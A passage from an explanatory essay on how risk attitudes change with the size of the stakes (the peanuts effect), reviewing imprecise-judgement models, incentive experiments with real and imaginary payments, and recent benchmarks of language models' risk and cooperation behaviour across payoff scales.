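A second experiment, which used drinks, gave results closer to those for money. When the outcomes were described as gains, 28 percent gambled over six cans of soft drink and 15 percent over six bottles of high-quality wine. But 12 percent gambled over 600 bottles of the same wine, so multiplying the stakes by a hundred made almost no difference. Shimizu and Udagawa attribute this to the vagueness of "high quality". In 2018 they asked 1,153 people about unspecified "commodities". For gains, they found a clear difference only between six low-quality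 items and 600 high-quality ones.

### Rough impressions of numbers

People might also behave this way without having any feelings about risk. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, a 2022 working paper revised in 2024, Khaw, Li and Woodford assume that people want as much money as possible on average but have only a rough impression of the numbers they see. Such a person does best to adjust each impression toward what is typical. If prizes are usually around $12 and one looks like $24, it is more likely to be a smaller prize that seemed too large than a larger one that seemed too small.

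In the model, errors are similar in percentage terms for small and large amounts. Khaw and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tried to remember prices and made similar percentage errors for cheap and expensive goods. If T is the average prize a person expects, their typical estimate of a prize X is

T^(1−γ) × X^γ, where γ = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

Here σ² is the variance of the logarithms of the prizes the person expects, and ν² is the variance of the error in their impression, also in logarithms. When impressions are exact, γ is 1 and the estimate equals X, but when they are very imprecise, γ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to T. With T = $12 and γ = 0.8, a $6 prize seems like $6.89 and a $24 prize like $20.89.

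A person who bids for the gamble multiplies this estimate by their estimate of the chance of winning. The bid is then proportional to X^γ while the expected value is proportional to X, so the bid as a share of expected value shrinks as the prize grows. On a graph with logarithms on both axes, this share falls in a straight line with a slope of −(1 − γ), which is between 0 and −1.

Rough impressions of probability work in a similar way. People adjust low chances upward and high chances downward, which produces a pattern much like prospect theory's probability weights. Khaw and colleagues also assume that judging a prize precisely takes effort, and that people make less effort when they will probably not win it. Their impressions of the prize are then less exact at low probabilities, so the line should be steepest there.

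The adjustment applies to losses too. People underestimate an unusually large loss and offer too little to avoid it, which looks like risk seeking. The model therefore predicts all four of Markowitz's results without using his utility curve.

### The bidding experiment

Khaw and colleagues had 28 students at Columbia University bid for gambles by moving a slider. The gambles involved gains or losses of $5.55, $7.85, $11.10, $15.70 or $22.20, with chances from 5 to 95 percent. For losses, students bid to avoid the gamble. Each gamble came up eight times in a shuffled order, because the model predicts how much a person's answers vary as well as their average. At the end, the experimenters drew one trial at random and compared the student's bid with a random bid from a computer, which rewards bidding what the gamble is worth.

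At every probability, bids as a share of expected value fell or stayed level as the amounts rose, following a roughly straight line on the logarithmic scale. The lines were steepest at low probabilities and about the same for gains and losses. For gains, students were mostly risk seeking at chances of 10 percent or less and risk averse at 30 percent or more. At 20 percent, they switched from risk seeking to risk aversion as the prize grew, which is the strong form of the peanuts effect.

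The evidence for an effect of stakes is modest, partly because the largest prize was only four times the smallest. The best-supported purely descriptive model had stake effects only when the chance of winning was below 30 percent. The data supported it over a model with no stake effects by about 50 to 1, after a penalty for its extra parameters.

Khaw and colleagues report much larger odds, 17 billion to 1, in favor of their theory over the best version of prospect theory they tried, which used a logarithmic value function. Little of that advantage has to do with the peanuts effect, and imprecision about probabilities mattered far more. When they removed imprecision about amounts, so that the theory no longer predicted any stake effects, the fit worsened by a factor of only 21, and the reduced theory still beat prospect theory by more than 800 million to 1.

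An experiment by Ryan Oprea, cited by Khaw and colleagues, also supports the general idea that imprecision, rather than a taste for risk, shapes people's answers about gambles. Oprea asked people to value a guaranteed payment of a stated fraction of a sum. Nobody could be disappointed by losing a gamble, yet the answers were biased in much the same way as answers about gambles. However, Oprea varied the fraction but not the sum, so his result bears more on probability weights than on the peanuts effect.

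The match between gains and losses is harder to reconcile with earlier work. If everyone behaved as the model predicts, Markowitz's full pattern should be common, but few of Scholten and Read's participants showed it. The bidding results describe an "average subject" built from the medians of 28 people, which can hide opposite responses to losses among individuals.

### Where the line crosses

A falling line implies a switch from risk seeking to risk aversion at the prize where the bid equals the expected value. If the ratio of bid to expected value is R at a prize of $5.55 and the slope is −b, the ratio at a prize of X is R × (X/5.55)^(−b). It reaches 1 when X = 5.55 × R^(1/b). The following values are invented, but they have the same general pattern as the results:

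| Chance of winning | Ratio at $5.55 | Slope | Ratio at $22.20 | Switch at a prize of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 | −0.30 | 1.32 | about $56 |
| 20% | 1.1 | −0.20 | 0.83 | about $9 |
| 80% | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.84 | about $0.67 |

Only the 20 percent gamble switches within the experiment's range of prizes. The other two rows would show only the weak form. Khaw and colleagues conclude that a wide enough range should reveal a switch at any probability.

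That conclusion depends on T, the average prize a person expects, which they may learn from the experiment itself. If every prize were a thousand times as large and people adjusted T to match, the switch point would also be a thousand times as high. This could explain why Bouchouicha and Vieider's value function flattened over hundreds of pounds in one experiment and over tens of thousands in the other. But the experiment can't be the only source of T. In the registered report on choice bracketing, each participant saw only one size of bet, and those who saw larger bets were still more cautious. They must have brought some sense of what counts as a large sum from everyday life.

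A wide range of prizes creates another difficulty, because it raises σ² and so brings γ closer to 1. In the bidding experiment σ² was about 0.26, so a γ of 0.8 would mean an error variance of 0.065. Scholten and Read's first experiment had six amounts, each ten times the last, which gives a σ² of about 15. With the same error variance, γ would be about 0.996, and the ratio of bid to expected value would fall by only 5 percent between the smallest and largest prizes. Yet most participants switched from the gamble to the sure amount as the amounts grew. Imprecise judgement can explain this only if people kept expecting a much narrower range of amounts than they saw, or if their impressions were far less precise than in the bidding experiment.

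### Why bids and choices differ

Scholten and Read's participants also chose between two options, and the model predicts weaker stake effects for choices than for bids. In a choice, the person has a rough impression of both the sure amount and the prize, and adjusts both toward what is typical. If γ is 0.8 for each, doubling both amounts raises both estimates by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, so the person has no reason to change their choice.

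A bid works differently because the person has to put a dollar figure on the gamble. Doubling the prize still raises their estimate by a factor of 1.74. But the slider offers every possible amount on every trial, so a position that looks like $8 gives the person no information about whether $8 is typical, and no reason to adjust that impression. The bid therefore rises by a factor of 1.74 while the expected value doubles, and the person seems more risk averse.

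In Khaw and colleagues' notation, β is the slope of the line and γ_c is the value of γ for the sure amount. The two slopes are related by

1 + β(bids) = γ_c × (1 + β(choices)).

If γ for the prize is 0.8, the slope for bids is −0.2. If γ_c is also 0.8, the slope for choices is zero. If people perceive the sure amount more exactly than the prize, with a γ_c of 0.9, the slope for choices is about −0.11. Choices can therefore show the peanuts effect, but less strongly than bids do. Prospect theory doesn't predict this difference, because it gives each gamble the same value no matter how the experimenter asks about it.

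The prediction reconciles the bidding experiment with one that Khaw, Woodford and colleagues published in 2021. Participants chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and how often they gambled depended on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, not on the size of either. Two other groups found the same in similar experiments. Alone, these results would suggest there is no peanuts effect. Khaw and colleagues point out that in the paid experiments that did find stake effects, participants typically stated certainty equivalents.

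Hogarth and Einhorn's third study is an exception, since it found the effect in paid choices between a gamble and a sure amount. This result is consistent with the model if people perceive sure amounts more exactly than uncertain prizes. A direct test would collect both bids and choices from the same people about the same gambles, over a range much wider than fourfold.

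## What small payments do to experiments on risk

Most experiments on risk pay each participant a few dollars. If people become more cautious as the possible gains grow, these experiments understate how cautious the same people would be with a year's salary or an inheritance. To measure the difference, some researchers have paid far more than usual, and others have looked for cheaper substitutes for large payments.

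### Experiments that paid more

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people at three American universities a list of ten choices between two gambles. The safer gamble paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row both gambles had a 1/10 chance of paying their higher amount, in the second row 2/10, and so on up to certainty in the tenth. The safer gamble has the higher expected value through row four ($1.76 against $1.60 in that row), and the riskier one does from row five on ($1.98 against $1.80 in that row). A risk-neutral person makes four safe choices and then switches. Each additional safe choice indicates more risk aversion.

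Participants then worked through the same list with every amount multiplied by 20, 50 or 90. Most did this first with imaginary money and then with real money. They had to give up their winnings from the small list before the large paid round, so that nobody started it richer. When the amounts were multiplied by 90, the safer gamble paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one paid $346.50 or $9.

With real money, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 on the small-stakes list to 6.0, 6.8 and 7.2 as the stakes grew. Of the 150 people who faced amounts 20 times as large, 84 became more cautious and 20 became less cautious. Six of the 18 people who faced amounts 90 times as large took the safer gamble in every row except the last. In row nine, that meant giving up $136 in expected value to avoid a 1/10 chance of getting only $9. But most people were already risk averse on the small-stakes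 list, so this is the weak form of the peanuts effect.

Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also called *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, objected that the large paid list always came after the small one, so practice rather than money might have changed people's answers. They gave 123 students the small list and then one with amounts ten times as large. Another 55 students saw only the large list. They measured caution with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is one minus the exponent of the power function, and zero means risk neutral. The coefficient was 0.37 on the small list, 0.74 on the large list when it came second, and 0.57 on the large list alone. The stakes therefore accounted for 0.20 of the apparent rise of 0.37, and the order for the rest.

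Holt and Laury's reply, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects* (2005), describes a new experiment with 216 students in Virginia, most of whom saw only one list. The table gives the average number of safe choices in all three experiments.

| Experiment and payment | Small list | ×10 | ×20 | ×50 | ×90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, real money | 5.2 | | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
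| Original, imaginary money | | | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| South Carolina, real, small list first | 5.3 | 6.4 | | | |
| South Carolina, real, large list only | | 6.0 | | | |
| Virginia, real, small list first | 6.1 | | 7.1 | | |
| Virginia, real, one list each | 5.7 | | 6.7 | | |
| Virginia, imaginary, one list each | 5.6 | | 5.7 | | |

In Virginia, multiplying real payments by 20 led to one more safe choice on average, whether or not the same people saw both the small-payment and large-payment lists. Those who saw both made 0.4 more safe choices on the large list than those who saw it alone. This gap may reflect a difference between the groups rather than an effect of order, because it was the same on the small list, which nobody had practiced for. The effect of stakes holds up despite the dispute, but the size of the order effect remains uncertain.

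How large a payment feels depends on a person's income. Kachelmeier and Shehata (1992), in *Examining Risk Preferences under High Monetary Incentives*, ran sessions in China because their budget could pay participants much more there relative to their incomes. In the best-paid condition, participants earned three times their normal monthly income in two hours. According to EconPort's online handbook page *Experimental testing of Risk Aversion*, students in Beijing named the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble and then drew a card with an offer on it. They received the offer if it was at least their price, and otherwise played the gamble.

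People asked for less relative to expected value when the prizes were large. But even at the highest stakes, they asked for well over the expected value of gambles with a low chance of winning. Part of this may come from the method, since people tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. As Holt and Laury point out, selling prices can therefore make people look risk seeking when buying prices would make them look risk averse. So the Chinese results are better evidence that people become more cautious as the stakes rise than of the point at which they stop seeking risk.

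Kachelmeier and Shehata also worried that participants who saw the prizes rise might have taken this as a cue to change their answers. Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2010), in *Incentive Effects on Risk Attitude in Small Probability Prospects*, avoided this by giving different people different prizes. Students in Lyon compared a list of sure amounts with a 10 percent chance of winning a prize, which was €10 for some and €100 for others. The average certainty equivalent was €1.66 for the €10 prize, where the gamble's expected value was €1, and €9.60 for the €100 prize, where it was €10. With the €10 prize, 35 of 40 people were risk seeking. With the €100 prize, 12 of 32 were risk seeking and 14 were risk averse.

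That result comes close to the strong form, although the average for the large prize was not reliably different from risk neutrality. The same students also decided how much to invest in a project with a 6 or 7 percent chance of success. Raising the prize from €4 to €40 lowered the ratio only from 1.88 to 1.52, and most people remained risk seeking. A tenfold increase can nearly eliminate risk seeking in one task but reduce it only modestly in another.

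### Can imaginary money stand in for real money?

When Kahneman and Tversky introduced prospect theory, they defended unpaid questions by assuming that people can usually tell what they would do if the choice were real. Holt and Laury's results count against this. Of the 93 people who answered the twentyfold list both hypothetically and for real money, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 were equally cautious and 7 were less cautious. People seem to underestimate how much they will avoid risk when the money is real.

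Yet several studies described earlier found large effects of stakes using imaginary money, including Hershey and Schoemaker's, Scholten and Read's and the British experiment with prizes up to £100,000. One difference is that the sure amounts in Scholten and Read's first experiment rose by a factor of 100,000, whereas Holt and Laury's payoffs rose by a factor of 90 at most. Scholten and Read's participants could also end up with nothing after turning down a certain gain, while Holt and Laury's riskier gamble always paid something and its alternative was usually uncertain too. People may find it easier to imagine regretting the loss of a sure $25,000 than to imagine how disappointed they would be with $9.

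The rising order of Scholten and Read's questions is an unlikely explanation, since randomizing the order did not change their conclusions. Holt and Laury's original participants also saw the list of choices with large hypothetical payoffs just after the one with small real payoffs, and they did not become more cautious.

Another possibility is that people take unpaid questions less seriously when paid ones surround them. Lefebvre and colleagues cite Daniel Read's criticism that Holt and Laury kept telling participants which choices were real. The Virginia experiment only partly answers this criticism, because its participants had already done other tasks for money, and the experimenter told the unpaid group that this task, unlike those, would not add to their earnings. People on an online panel who receive the same reward for any answer have no such contrast to react to.

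No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so the disagreement has no settled explanation. Only 36 people answered each unpaid list in Virginia, which may also have been too few to detect a small effect of imaginary stakes. Unpaid questions about very large sums are still useful for testing whether caution grows with the stakes, but they are a poor guide to how cautious people would be with real money.

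### Paying a few people well

Researchers who want real stakes on a small budget often ask everyone about large amounts and pay only some of them. Anderson, Freeborn and McAlvanah (2019), in *Pay Every Subject or Pay Only Some?*, tested this with 192 students, who all completed Holt and Laury's list under three conditions:

| Condition | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble | Average safe choices | Sure amount as good as an even chance of $100 |
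|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large amounts, everyone paid | $32 or $25.60 | $61.60 or $1.60 | 6.31 | $22.74 |
| Large amounts, one in eight paid | $32 or $25.60 | $61.60 or $1.60 | 6.01 | $27.24 |
| Small amounts, everyone paid | $4 or $3.20 | $7.70 or $0.20 | 5.75 | $30.14 |

Paying one participant in eight the full amount costs the experimenter the same on average as paying everyone an eighth as much. If participants ignored the draw that decides who gets paid, they would take as much risk as when everyone is paid in full. If they treated a one-in-eight chance of payment as equivalent to dividing every amount by eight, they would take as much risk as when everyone is paid an eighth. Their risk-taking fell about halfway between the two. Paying one person in eight is therefore better than paying everyone an eighth as much, but it still understates how cautious people are when everyone is paid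 in full.

Half of the students also saw a version that paid everyone but divided each chance of winning by eight, so that a 1/10 chance of $32 became a 1/80 chance. The overall odds are the same as when the amounts are large and one student in eight is paid, yet this version produced the most cautious choices. People evidently do not combine the payment draw and the gamble into a single set of odds.

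The method also changes which people look cautious, so it matters even to researchers who only want to compare participants with one another. Correlations between people's rankings in the three conditions ranged from 0.53 to 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order.

For studies that pay one person in eight, Anderson and colleagues propose subtracting 0.100 from the measured coefficient of relative risk aversion and dividing the result by 0.773. They report that this correction predicts a person's coefficient under full payment with a typical error of 0.147, compared with 0.247 for a simple regression. The correction cannot have a smaller error than the regression on the coefficients they measured, because it is a straight-line formula, and a regression line has the smallest squared error of any such formula on the same data. The correction may be useful for group averages, but it has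 not been shown to work for individuals.

Paying everyone for one randomly chosen decision seems safer. Anderson and colleagues note that in most tests, people gave the same answers as when experimenters paid them for every decision. Holt and Laury used this method too, though they thought it probably weakened the incentives.

*High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* proposes another substitute, in which participants earn chances of winning a fixed prize instead of earning money directly. The experimenter sets the rule that turns payoffs into chances. If each extra dollar of payoff adds less to the chance than the one before, a person who wants the prize should choose as a risk-averse person would. With a suitable rule, low payments reproduced Holt and Laury's high-stakes choices. But the experimenter has to know how people behave at high stakes to choose the rule, so the method cannot be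 used to discover that behavior.

### Small gambles one at a time

Small gambles can add up to a large one. Haisley, Mostafa and Loewenstein (2008) studied this in *Myopic risk-seeking*. They paid 122 travelers at a Pittsburgh bus station $5 to complete a survey and offered them $1 scratch-off lottery tickets. Buyers of such tickets lose about 47 cents per dollar on average. Some travelers received their money one dollar at a time and decided after each dollar whether to buy a ticket. Of those who received all $5 at once, some could choose how many tickets to buy and others could buy only five or none.

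People who decided one ticket at a time bought more than twice as many as those in either of the other groups. When the choice was five or none, 87 percent bought none. In a second experiment, deciding one at a time still led to more purchases when people learned each ticket's outcome before the next decision.

Haisley and colleagues suggest that a dollar seems too small to matter, while $5 matters more than five times as much. Suppose a $1 lottery ticket has an appeal of 1.5, and spending c dollars causes a displeasure of c^1.5. Spending $1 causes a displeasure of only 1, so a person who considers five tickets separately buys them all. Spending $5 at once causes a displeasure of 11.2, which exceeds the five tickets' combined appeal of 7.5, so the same person refuses the bundle. If they can choose how many tickets to buy at once, they buy one.

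This explanation extends the peanuts effect to spending, where the evidence is much less consistent than it is for gains. Haisley and colleagues offer a second explanation, that two chances in a thousand may not feel twice as good as one, which doesn't require any change in how much money matters. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Judging gambles separately sometimes discourages people from taking risks. Many people refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, because they are as likely to lose as to win. Over two plays, the chance of losing money overall falls to one in four, which makes the pair more attractive. An experiment that presents dozens of small gambles one by one therefore measures how people treat isolated gambles, and may not show which gambles they would accept as a package. Paying participants for one randomly chosen decision gives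 them even more reason to judge each gamble separately, since only one will count.

### From small stakes to large ones

Most researchers fit power functions, which imply constant relative risk aversion, so their predictions about larger sums miss the peanuts effect. *Risk Aversion Reversals* points out that when the model also allows for random error, its predictions can reverse the order of two people, so that the one who seemed more cautious at small stakes seems less cautious at large ones.

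In one of the paper's examples, Anne and Bob choose between $14 for sure and an even chance of $6 or $22. Anne is more risk averse, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.8 compared with Bob's 0.3, and she makes fewer errors. The model predicts that Anne will choose the sure amount 64 percent of the time and Bob 63 percent. If all the amounts triple, the predictions rise to 68 percent for Anne and 77 percent for Bob.

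The reversal occurs because, in the model, the chance of choosing the sure amount depends on how much more valuable it is than the gamble, relative to the typical size of the error. Tripling every amount multiplies that difference in value by 3^(1−r), where r is the coefficient. This is 3^0.2, or about 1.25, for Anne and 3^0.7, or about 2.16, for Bob. Since the errors stay the same size, Bob's choices become more consistent much faster than Anne's. Some pair of gambles will still produce a reversal even if the model lets error vary from person to person.

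The paper recommends value functions for which the ratio of two people's curvatures stays within bounds. The logarithmic function that best fitted Bouchouicha and Vieider's data meets this condition for gains if people differ only in how quickly their curves flatten. It also allows relative risk aversion to rise with the stakes.

No function makes it safe to predict far beyond the amounts tested. Holt and Laury fitted their paid choices, which ran from 10 cents to $346.50, with

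v(x) = (1 − e^(−0.029x^0.731))/0.029.

It works well within that range. It gives a certainty equivalent of $1.51 for an even chance of $4 and about $28 for an even chance of $100, so the relative risk premium rises from 25 to 43 percent. But it gives a certainty equivalent of only $77 for an even chance of $10,000, and the same for an even chance of $1 million.

A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about large sums should therefore vary the stakes within the study, preferably over a wide range. Showing people the amounts in different orders, or giving different people different amounts, keeps the effect of stakes separate from the effect of practice. The researcher should also use the same kind of question throughout, since bids, selling prices and choices can give different answers. If the budget allows only one level of payment, constant relative risk aversion may be an acceptable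 approximation near that level, as Harrison and colleagues suggest for some auction experiments, but the conclusions should then be limited to stakes of about that size.

### Language models

Similar experiments have now been run on large language models. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered six models hypothetical even-odds gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Four frontier models grew more cautious as the stakes rose. The relative risk premium went from roughly zero to 8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5 to 15 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10 to 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. These models showed only the weak form of the peanuts effect, because they were neutral or mildly risk averse at $10. Two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4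 Maverick, stayed close to risk neutral throughout. Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the frontier models may be reproducing human patterns in their training data or may have learned caution in later training. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, by Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), gives some reason to doubt that models simply imitate people. They had five other models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating, and multiplied the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Every model's rate of cooperation changed, often in opposite directions and mostly at the smallest scales, whereas stakes usually have modest effects on human cooperation. This evidence is indirect, because cooperation is not the same as risk taking.
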